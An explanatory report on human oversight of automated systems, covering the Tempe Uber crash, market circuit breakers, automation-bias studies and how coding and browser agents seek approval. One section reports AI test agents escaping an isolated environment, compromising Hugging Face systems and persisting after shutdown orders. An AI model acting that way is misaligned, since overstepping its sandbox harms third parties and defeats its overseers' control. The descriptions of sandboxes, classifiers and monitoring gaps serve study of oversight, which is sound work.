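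AI agents could make the shortage worse, since they produce more work for people to check. The Straits Times mentions an eight-month study at a US technology company, where a surge in productivity from generative AI came with "cognitive fatigue, burnout, and weakened decision-making". If tired reviewers need longer for each case, an office that plans around their morning speed will overestimate how much they can review in the late afternoon.

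### The last seconds before a crash

Driving is one of the settings where the time a person has to intervene has been measured most precisely. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data and cameras in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

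| Seconds before impact | Automated system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | First detects the pedestrian, but classifies her as a vehicle | |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency; holds back braking for one second without an alert | |
| About 1 | | Looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Turns the steering wheel |
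| 0.7 after impact | | Brakes |

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. An attentive operator, it found, would probably have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. It also blamed Uber's weak safety culture, including its failure to guard against this kind of inattention. But the alert came far too late to help, leaving an operator who relied on it a fifth of a second to respond.

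Nineteen minutes before the crash, the same operator had taken manual control three seconds after an alert. At 44 mph, with the strongest braking the automated system allowed, the car needed about 28 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 1.4 seconds at full speed. By this rough calculation, the alert should have come at least 4.4 seconds before the car would have reached the point of impact at full speed. But one earlier reaction is weak evidence of how fast she would have responded in an emergency, and weaker evidence of how fast other drivers would. In a Volvo Cars experiment described in The Straits Times, almost 30 per cent of people didn't take over at all and let a semi-autonomous car drive into an object on the road.

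The car detected the pedestrian more than 4.4 seconds before impact, but the system didn't then predict that she would enter the car's path. If it had sounded an alert for every object beside the road, the operator would have heard alerts constantly. To alert the operator early but only rarely, the system had to predict the pedestrian's movement correctly. It repeatedly failed to, partly because it discarded her tracking history each time it reclassified her.

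Uber's setup switched off the car's standard safety system whenever the car drove itself. Volvo, which built the car, later simulated how that system would have responded. It would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. Braking alone avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, and in the other three it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. Volvo was testing its own system and assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the real result might have been worse. Even so, a warning 2.5 seconds before impact is too late for someone who needs three seconds to respond, while automatic braking could still work at 1.4 seconds.

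International rules for cars on sale take a different approach from Uber's test programme. UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself within a lane but may ask the driver to take over. It dates from June 2020 and entered into force in January 2021, according to the United Nations (2020), which lists 57 parties. The text, from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires the system to manage all situations, including failures, while it is active. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must perform a "minimum risk manoeuvre", which generally means stopping safely.

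The regulation therefore gives the driver a chance to take over, but requires the car to handle the final seconds if she doesn't. Uber's system in Tempe, by contrast, left emergencies to the operator. If a person needs three seconds to take control, a system that hands over control only in emergencies will usually do so too late.

In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver and that the vehicle may lack traditional driver controls. GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules, lists the UN regulation as number 185 and notes late changes to its fallback requirements, which cover what happens when the system can't continue. When there is no driver to take over, these requirements matter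 more than any takeover time.

### Halts in the stock market

US stock exchanges can't wait for someone to judge whether a crash makes sense, so they halt trading automatically and give people time afterwards. Trading halts when the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7, 13 or 20 per cent from the previous day's close, according to *5 things you should know about*, a guide from the trading firm Optiver. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, from the US securities regulator, the SEC, states that trading stops for 15 minutes at the first two thresholds and for the rest of the day at the third.

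Exchanges set a separate limit for individual shares, a price band around the share's average over the preceding five minutes. If the price reaches the edge of the band and doesn't move back within 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses. The 15-second wait filters out brief jumps, much as Uber's one-second delay was meant to. Traders can tolerate the wait because a bad price for 15 seconds costs some of them money but rarely does more serious harm.

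According to the broker TD Ameritrade, the Dow Jones index fell 9 per cent in about ten minutes in May 2010 and then quickly recovered. The drop did not trigger a market-wide trading halt because the lowest threshold was then a 10 per cent fall in the Dow. The SEC replaced the thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in February 2013. The new ones halted trading on four days in March 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic.

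The mechanism worked as designed in those halts, but we can't tell from them how far prices would have fallen without it. When the New York Stock Exchange asked the SEC to make the rules permanent, it described them fairly modestly, as a way to slow the effects of extreme price declines. A person still has to use the 15 minutes well, and the halt doesn't help a trader who spends it trying to reach a colleague.

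### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, people missed the window by days. The dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident:

- 8 July: OpenAI's agents, which it was testing in an isolated environment, reach the internet, and the events leading to the attack begin.
- 11 to 13 July: the attack peaks, and the agents compromise part of Hugging Face's systems.
- 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the intrusion.
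- 19 July: a monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity in its own systems.
- 20 July: OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the attack, informs Hugging Face and starts containment.
- 21 July: OpenAI publicly discloses its role.

OpenAI discovered its agents' link to the attack 12 days after the attack began and a week after it peaked. It had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) dates the detection of the intrusion to "earlier this week", so Hugging Face noticed the attack several days before OpenAI did. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, attributes OpenAI's delay to inadequate monitoring, which failed to alert the researchers running the tests.

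There had been earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the same kind of cybersecurity test. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 5 July, after an outage, another alert led OpenAI to take the affected service offline. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't see the significance of the communication between the agents, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, a day before the attack began. Staff had noticed the warnings both times but hadn't understood what they meant, so a louder alarm would probably not have helped.

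OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response, but adds that it is judging with hindsight. That qualification is fair, because on 27 June nobody knew which unusual alert would lead to an attack. Still, the on-call staff needed little certainty to justify pausing a test, because a pause delays it and wastes some computing time, while a missed attack harms another company.

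Even after OpenAI had understood the situation and decided to act, stopping the models took time. On 23 July it reported that it had shut down all workloads using the relevant family of models, but it then found another version still running and shut that down on 29 July, nine days after containment began. According to the research organisation METR, which Forlini quotes, hundreds of agents took up one agent's method within hours. A response that takes days is too slow for that, however early in the attack it starts, so when the isolation fails, it has to stop such agents automatically.

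### When people are too slow

If the person can't respond sooner, the simplest way to postpone the harm is to delay the effect of the system's decision. For example, a benefits office could continue each claimant's payment for a week after the program proposes stopping it. This would cost some money, since a few claimants would be paid when they weren't owed anything, but an official would have five working days to respond instead of three hours. The delay has to be longer than the wait for review, or the payment will stop before the official reaches the case.

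Making an action reversible also helps. An agent that moves files to a folder for 30 days before deleting them gives people a month to find a mistake, though they still have to notice it in time. Some harm can't be reversed at all. After the July attack, Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials but could not undo an outsider's having seen the data. Calling an action reversible when only part of it is can give the office false confidence. For example, a claimant may get her money back after she has already lost her flat.

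A third way is to introduce a new system in stages. The faulty version of the benefits program in the earlier example wrongly stopped 300 payments over ten nights. If the office had first used it on a tenth of claimants, the same ten nights would have produced 30 wrong stops. Three errors a night are harder to spot than 30, but even if the office took 20 nights to notice them, there would be 60 wrong stops, still far fewer than 300. Staging works best when someone checks the first cases instead of waiting for complaints.

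Finally, the office can choose what happens if nobody responds. For payment stops, the safe default is to send the money. For the purchasing agent, it is to place no new orders. The wrong default can undo every other safeguard. If a stop takes effect automatically after the week's delay, an overloaded office will still stop payments that nobody has examined, and the delay will only have postponed those stops.

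When a default takes effect, nobody has made a decision about that case. Whoever chose the default, perhaps years earlier, has the most influence. An office that wants to know whether its officials really have the final decision should therefore count how many cases end because time ran out. If 480 of 600 cases a day end this way, the officials decide only a fifth of the total.

### When stopping is dangerous

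Stopping isn't always the safe response. Uber delayed emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily. That fear had some basis. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. The count doesn't show whether sudden braking caused any of these collisions, but it does show that braking on a busy road has to allow for the traffic behind.

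Whether to stop depends on how likely the alarm is to be genuine. Let q be that probability, A the harm that stopping would prevent if the alarm is genuine, and B the harm that stopping itself would do. Stopping is worthwhile when

qA > B

If pausing the purchasing agent costs €200 in late orders and an overrun would cost €4,000, a pause is worthwhile whenever q is above 5 per cent, so the office can accept up to 19 false alarms for every genuine one. For a car on a fast road, B may include injuries to the people behind, so q has to be higher before braking is worthwhile. Waiting a second lets the car check whether the hazard is real, but in Tempe that second took up most of the time in which braking could still have helped. The NTSB concluded that the system increased the risk by not braking hard when it could no longer avoid a crash, since braking can make an unavoidable crash less severe.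 Uber later changed the system to brake in those cases too.

UN Regulation No. 157 reduces B by controlling how the car stops. A car may use automated lane keeping above 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimum risk manoeuvre, for example to reach the hard shoulder. During the manoeuvre, it may change lanes only if that reduces the risk, and normally not in the first three seconds. So the manufacturer has to build a safer way of stopping before the car may drive itself at higher speeds. The benefits office could likewise build and test a way to hold back the 140 stops, while still paying everyone else, before it allows the program to run every night.

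Market halts also do harm, because someone who urgently needs cash can't sell shares during one. After 3:25 p.m., falls of 7 or 13 per cent no longer halt trading, presumably because the market closes at four and a 15-minute halt would take up much of the remaining trading time.

A halt also needs a rule for ending it. Stock trading restarts after 15 minutes whether or not anyone has understood the fall, which makes sense where a long closure would cause harm. After the Hugging Face attack, restarting on a timer would have been reckless. OpenAI kept the test involved in the attack switched off, decided separately whether to restart each model workload, and did not automatically approve even lower-risk cybersecurity tests.

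## How well people catch AI errors

An official who has the right case in front of her and enough time to study it may still approve a wrong decision. The best-known reason is automation bias, which leads to two kinds of mistake. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls it an error of commission when a person follows wrong advice, and an error of omission when she misses a problem the system did not flag.

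The official makes an error of commission if she stops a claimant's benefits because the program misread a redundancy payment, even though the payslip is in the file. Suppose the office has also underpaid another claimant for months, but the program checks only for overpayments. If the official used to look for underpayments and no longer does, she makes an error of omission. Reviewing the program's list more carefully won't reveal the underpayment, because that claimant isn't on the list.

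*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in flight experiments published by Skitka and colleagues in 1999, people cross-checked less when they had an automated aid, and followed recommendations they would not have made themselves. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments on knee scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. Because this figure is a share of their errors, the clinicians may still have made fewer errors in total than they would have without the AI.

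### Rare errors and high volume

A reviewer who nearly always finds the program right comes to expect it to be right. The official can properly review about 15 cases in a morning. If the program is wrong once in 100 cases, she encounters an error roughly every seven mornings, but at once in 1,000 cases this becomes every 67 mornings, or more than three months of work.

A more accurate program can therefore make its reviewers less likely to catch errors, though claimants may still be better off overall. Suppose a program handles 1,000 cases a day and its error rate falls from 5 to 1 per cent, while its reviewers become less alert and catch 40 per cent of the errors instead of 80. They then miss six errors a day instead of ten. But they also catch only four instead of 40, so at €20 a review, each error caught costs €5,000 instead of €500. The office would probably do better to review fewer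 cases more thoroughly.

Higher volume brings no such benefit. If the same program handles 5,000 cases a day and the hurried reviewers catch only a fifth of the errors, 40 get through instead of six. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that very frequent or rushed approval requests can make reviews worse. According to *LAAF* (2026), well-written output is another risk, and review can turn into "ceremonial sign-off". A language model can justify a wrong decision as fluently as a right one, so the official can't judge a decision by the quality of the writing.

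### The hardest task with the least practice

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why automation makes the remaining human work harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, who must also watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that operators keep only by practising, and the machine now does the work that gave them practice.

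Watching an automatic system is also difficult. Bainbridge cited research finding that even a highly motivated person can't pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a source of information that rarely changes. And if the designers chose a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, the operator may have no good way to tell whether a particular decision is right. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most investment in operator training.

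In the benefits office, the program would resolve the simple mismatches and leave the official with harder cases, such as a self-employed claimant with income from three countries. A new official would have to handle that case without having learned from hundreds of easier ones.

Some of the most direct evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the detector was introduced. The share in which a doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations to 22.4 per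 cent of 648 (95 per cent confidence interval for the fall: 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Patients in the later period were slightly younger and more often male, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, from 0.54 to 0.43, but that could be due to chance. If AI was the cause, the doctors may have become used to a system that marked adenomas for them and searched less carefully, without losing any skill. They had 27.6 years of experience on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma within three months.

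Okumura and colleagues found no such decline in a Japanese-led study that followed doctors at a single centre for three years and compared more than 4,700 matched examinations. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on the study, reports that detection without AI did not get worse and that doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. Some of the researchers had developed the AI system, which is a reason for caution. Both studies concern image-recognition systems, so they are only indirect evidence about people who review the work of language models.

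A hospital might accept some loss of doctors' unaided skill because AI improves detection while it is running. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which it raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. The loss matters most when the AI is off, or when the doctor has to find a growth that the AI missed.

### People, AI and the two together

To justify using a reviewer to catch errors, an office has to show that the program and the reviewer together do better than the program alone, not just better than the reviewer alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined. In more than 95 per cent of the combined systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

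People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a medium to large effect, but worse than whichever was better alone, people or AI, by 0.23. The result depended heavily on which was better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, improving on people alone by 0.46. Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

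In one set of experiments in the collection, people working with AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better than either alone on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 69 per cent. In classifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, a reviewer is least useful where the AI is better than she is, which is also where an office would most like to use the AI.

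Nearly all of those experiments used older AI. In October 2026, the same researchers published a new analysis in *AutoAnalysis* limited to generative AI, such as language models (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). It drew on 420 papers and found much the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. That loss is larger than in the earlier analysis, but the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap, so the difference doesn't show that the problem has grown.

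The second estimate is based on only 171 comparisons, since most of the papers didn't test the AI alone. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, so many of the models are probably older than those now in use. Still, in two largely separate sets of studies, a person who made the final decision with an AI's help usually did no better than the person alone or the AI alone, whichever was better.

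### Cognitive surrender

Those averages combine many ways of using AI. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) controlled a chatbot's mistakes to see what effect they had. In three experiments at the Wharton business school and online, a total of 1,372 participants worked on seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

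Participants could choose to consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short justification each time. In the first experiment, with 359 people, those without a chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. Those with one solved 71.0 per cent when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 79.8 per cent of the time.

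Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning people adopt an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of working out their own. Access to the chatbot also raised participants' confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 per cent, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. An office would therefore learn little by asking its officials how sure they are.

Relying on the chatbot may have been reasonable, because at these rates, access to it raises people's average score if it is right more than about 36 per cent of the time. But relying on it also makes people poor safeguards against its errors, because they are less likely to solve a puzzle with wrong advice than with no advice.

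The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Its age matters less than usual because the researchers produced the errors deliberately. A newer model would make fewer mistakes of its own, but people might be even less prepared for them. The study's setting matters more, because participants were solving puzzles and nobody's income depended on the answers. Officials who review benefits decisions might check more carefully, though they would also see many more cases.

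### Professionals and a discriminatory AI

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found a different failure among professionals. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. In summer 2023, each chose whom to hire or lend to from 12 pairs of applicants. The applicants were real people who had done sums or played a trust game, and the professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well.

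About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received them from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans. The researchers told both AI groups which kind they had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Both systems were random forests, which are older and much simpler than language models.

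The professionals followed both systems equally often. Those who decided alone slightly favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference but did not remove bias by nationality. Professionals who used the generic AI instead discriminated against women and Italians. In every group, professionals' own preferences still affected their choices.

Yet even when an AI clearly preferred one applicant, the professionals chose that person only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this reluctance to follow the AI as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. It didn't protect the applicants, because the AI still shifted the professionals' choices enough to reverse who lost out. An employer that counted overrides would have found many, and might have wrongly concluded that its staff were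 correcting the AI.

In interviews afterwards, 13 participants said their role was to represent their employer, and they were largely unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The Commission's summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), concludes that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

### Green's critique of oversight policies

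In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies and argued that they rely on officials to recognise and override an algorithm's mistakes, which experiments suggest people do badly. In one experiment that he ran with Yiling Chen, a risk score did not make participants' decisions about criminal defendants more accurate.

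Green's second objection is that the policies let a government justify using a program it would otherwise have to reject, because it believes officials will catch the errors. When the program harms someone, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who signed off. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, as The Straits Times recounts, calls someone in that position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame as the front of a car absorbs an impact. After the Uber crash in Tempe, for example, prosecutors charged the operator but not the company.

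Green would move the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and present evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case.

People may add value when they know something the system doesn't, such as what a claimant has told them, but most of these experiments can't test this. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately limited their AI to information the professionals also saw, so the professionals had no facts of their own to contribute. The bird experiment offers some indirect support, since people who were better than the AI also improved on it, but their advantage was skill rather than extra information.

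This reply justifies review only by an official who gathers new facts, not by one who reads the same record as the program and signs. People can also overestimate what they know. The professionals in the EU study thought they were better than the AI at judging an applicant's particular situation, yet most would have made better choices by following it.

Another reply is that results depend on how the review is designed, so a poor result shows only that one arrangement failed. Green could accept this and still ask for evidence that a given office's arrangement works. His critique is strongest against laws that require a reviewer but not such evidence, including the EU AI Act's human oversight rules. It is weaker as a claim about what people can do, as some of the remedies show.

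### Which remedies work

In their third experiment, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave tested the effect of combining rewards with feedback. One group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had been right. This group overrode wrong advice 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent in the other group. It also followed correct advice slightly more often, so its members hadn't simply become suspicious of the chatbot.

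| Share of puzzles solved | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The improvement is large, but wrong advice still lowered the score by about 19 percentage points in the group with rewards, compared with about 12 in the group without them. Rewards and feedback seem to have made people work harder on every puzzle, including those they solved alone. It is also unclear from the experiment whether the money or the feedback mattered more.

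The rewards were cheap, but feedback would take a lot of staff time in a benefits office, where the correct decisions aren't known in advance and someone would have to work them out independently. Checking 5 per cent of 600 cases a day, at 12 minutes each, would take six hours, or one reviewer's entire day. Both the professionals in the EU study and the Commission's researchers asked for this kind of feedback, so it may be worth the time.

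Asking people to decide before they see the advice also reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in 2021, along with making people wait for the advice or ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best. In an office, the main drawback is the extra time. If the official can check a proposal in four minutes but needs 12 to decide the case herself, deciding first triples the time she spends on it. She may also keep her own answer after seeing the advice, which makes the result worse if the program is usually better than she is.

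The evidence for forced pauses is less direct, because Shaw and Nave's second experiment tested a time limit instead. Allowing only 30 seconds per puzzle cut accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent among people working without the chatbot, and from 20.4 to 12.1 per cent among frequent chatbot users who received wrong advice. But people followed wrong advice at about the same rate with the limit (72.3 per cent) as without it (74.6 per cent). Extra time may therefore be more helpful to reviewers who already doubt the program than to those who don't. Pausing for 30 seconds on each of 600 cases a day would also take five hours of staff time.

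Studies of whether explanations help have had mixed results. Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2024 analysis that neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly changed the combined performance of people and AI. In the 2026 analysis, people improved more on their unaided performance when the AI's output came with an explanation, but the researchers say this pattern still needs testing because the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, explanations about fairness made the outcomes fairer.

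*Trusting the Tool* cites a plausible reason for the mixed results. Explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone. A link to the tax record that caused the mismatch would help the benefits official more than a paragraph on how the program weighs risk. But even a clear explanation may not be enough. The professionals in the EU study could see on screen that the generic AI had marked an applicant down for being a woman, yet its recommendations still influenced them.

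People in the study who knew their AI might discriminate followed it as often as people who had the fair AI. This also casts doubt on the effectiveness of the kind of warning that might satisfy the EU AI Act's rule on automation bias.

A more promising change is to give the person and the AI different parts of the task. In the benefits office, the program would find the mismatches and the official would find out why they occurred, instead of repeating the program's work. The 2026 analysis links this kind of division to better results, even compared with whichever of the two does better alone. The 2024 analysis found only three experiments that had planned such a division in advance, and their average gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Dividing the task also takes more work than signing off on the program's output, because the official has to investigate.

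Planting known errors could help offset the rarity of real ones. If the office adds a mistake to one case in 50, an official who reviews 15 cases a morning will see a planted error about every three or four mornings, however rarely the program errs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting errors to test reviewers, along with limiting each reviewer's load, but testing reviewers doesn't necessarily make them better at catching errors. Officials would also spend about 2 per cent of their review time on cases with planted errors, and the office would need a reliable way to keep those errors out of the payment file.

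Because of the half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge describes, an office could rotate officials to other work before they tire, but it would have to train more people and hand over unfinished cases. The limit applies to watching a source where little happens, so it may be more relevant to someone who monitors an AI agent than to someone who investigates one claim after another.

The Straits Times notes that airlines train pilots in how automation can fail and encourage them to fly by hand occasionally to keep their skills. The colonoscopy study suggests that unaided practice may not be enough. After the Polish centres introduced AI, their doctors still performed 648 of 1,382 examinations (47 per cent) without it, and detection fell in those examinations. An office that sets aside days for deciding cases without the program should therefore measure how well its officials do on them.

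## Approving and stopping AI agents

An AI agent takes actions while it works, whereas an official reviewing a list of proposals can read each one before anything happens. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. One request can lead to hundreds of actions, so somebody has to choose which ones need a person's approval.

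Suppose a developer at the benefits office asks a coding agent to stop the matching program from reading a one-off redundancy payment as a monthly wage, and to correct the records of 300 claimants. People at the office can step in at five points.

The developer's manager first decides whether an agent should do this job at all. Refusing is easiest at this stage because there is nothing to undo. The developer then chooses which tools the agent gets. She might give it the program's code and a copy of the claimant database, but no password for the live one. This limits the damage from later mistakes, because without the password the agent can't change live records even if she approves a command she hasn't read.

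The agent reads the code and proposes changing one function, running the tests and updating the 300 records. At this stage she might notice that the same function also handles holiday pay. Once the fix works on the copy, the agent asks to update the live database, and she has to check that the command selects 300 claimants and not 300,000. Finally, she reviews the result by comparing the records before and after the update. If the noon payment file has already gone out, this review can find a mistake but is too late to prevent it.

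### Four ways to supervise an agent

If the developer approves each action, she sees the exact command before it runs, but she may have to review hundreds of commands. A command may also just run a script that the agent wrote earlier, and the danger may be in the script, which the command doesn't show. Two commands that look harmless can also do harm together, for example if one copies a table of claimants to a file and the next uploads the file.

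A plan is easier to judge because it is in plain language and covers the whole task, but it can lack detail. For example, "Update the affected records" leaves out how the agent will find them. The agent may also depart from the plan later. According to Anthropic's documentation, a user of its coding agent, Claude Code, can approve a plan and turn off most later approval prompts with the same choice. A developer who likes the plan may not realise how many later actions she has also approved.

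She can also set limits in advance, such as confining the agent to one folder with no internet access. Ordinary software enforces these limits, so they don't depend on her attention. They fail when the agent does harm within them, such as deleting a test that would have caught wrong payments, or when people set them too loosely. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that a "sizable minority" of internal users at OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program. A limit that she only types into the conversation is weaker. Claude Code checks actions against an instruction such as "don't push", but can lose the instruction when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a formal deny rule for anything that needs a hard guarantee.

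The remaining option is to let the agent work while she watches and interrupts. She sees its commands, results and explanations, and can use her knowledge of the office to spot mistakes. But a two-second database update will finish before she has read the command. Watching suits slow or reversible work, though few people can stay attentive for hours.

Most products combine these methods, much as Singapore's checkpoints combine limits with approvals.

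### When current agents ask

Whether Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, needs approval for an action depends mainly on where the action takes place. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer enforced by the operating system. By default, it can read files, edit them and run commands in its working folder without asking, but it needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. It also always needs approval for a connected tool's action that is labelled destructive, though this safeguard relies on the tool's maker to apply the label. The user decides these requests unless she chooses Auto-review, in which a separate AI agent decides them.

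Claude Code used to ask the user before most edits and commands. In August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its plans. In this mode a second AI model, the classifier, screens actions in the user's place. Recent versions extend the default to every plan. Claude Code first applies the user's own rules to any action they match, and it generally doesn't check reading files or editing them in the working folder. The classifier screens most of the rest. Among many other things, it blocks changes to live systems, mass deletion of cloud storage and irreversible destruction of older files. The developer can usually lift a block by naming the action and what makes it dangerous, so for the claimant records she would have to mention the live database specifically.

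Browser agents tend to decide when to involve the user by type of action. In manual mode, Claude in Chrome presents a plan that lists the websites it will visit, and asks again before downloading a file or entering sensitive information. It is also not allowed to make purchases or permanently delete anything in any mode, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. Gemini in Chrome may hand the task back to the user to complete a payment, accept terms or create an account, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. It is meant to ask for confirmation before sending messages, changing the user's data or submitting forms.

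By default, ChatGPT's cloud browser asks before using a website and asks separately before taking consequential actions (MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature*). Mistral's agent is stricter about connected tools, asking before it creates, modifies, sends, posts or deletes anything in an external system (Mistral's *Safety and approvals*).

Rules based on action type are easy to explain but don't account for how much is at stake. A rule for web forms, for example, would treat a library search and a benefits claim the same way. Such rules also raise a question of fairness, because Google tells users that they are responsible for what Gemini does, including unexpected purchases. If a user's responsibility shouldn't exceed her authority, it is reasonable to hold her responsible for a purchase she confirmed, but much less reasonable for one she never saw.

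An agent also needs a rule for what to do when it gets no answer. Codex doesn't run an action if its automated reviewer fails or times out, and Claude Code denies an action when its classifier's server returns no verdict. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, launched in 2025, could sometimes go ahead without feedback it had requested, according to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*. Its user could pause it at any time but had to be present to do so.

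### How often people approve and interrupt

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy and Anthropic's August announcement give the most detailed usage figures, all for Claude Code.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approve | 97% |
| Proposed plans that users reject | 39% |
| Sessions with full auto-approval, users with fewer than 50 sessions | About 20% |
| Sessions with full auto-approval, users with 750 sessions | Over 40% |
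| Turns that users interrupt, after about 10 sessions | 5% |
| Turns that more experienced users interrupt | About 9% |
| Interactive sessions that start with permission checks off | 25% |

A turn is one stretch of work between the moment the agent starts and the moment it stops. The median lasts about 45 seconds.

Most commands are probably harmless, so the 97 per cent approval rate doesn't prove that people approve them without reading. Users reject plans more often, which is consistent with closer reading, but they may reject a plan because they want a different feature, not because it is dangerous.

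Anthropic thinks auto-approval and interruption both rise because experienced users stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong. That may be right, but the reasons for interrupting are little evidence about safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). None of the five most common reasons was that an action looked dangerous. Anthropic used its own model to classify the reasons, and the study covers one company's product, used mostly for programming.

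To find out whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task. The testers knew it was an evaluation, but not what it measured. Once in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. The testers blocked it in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent.

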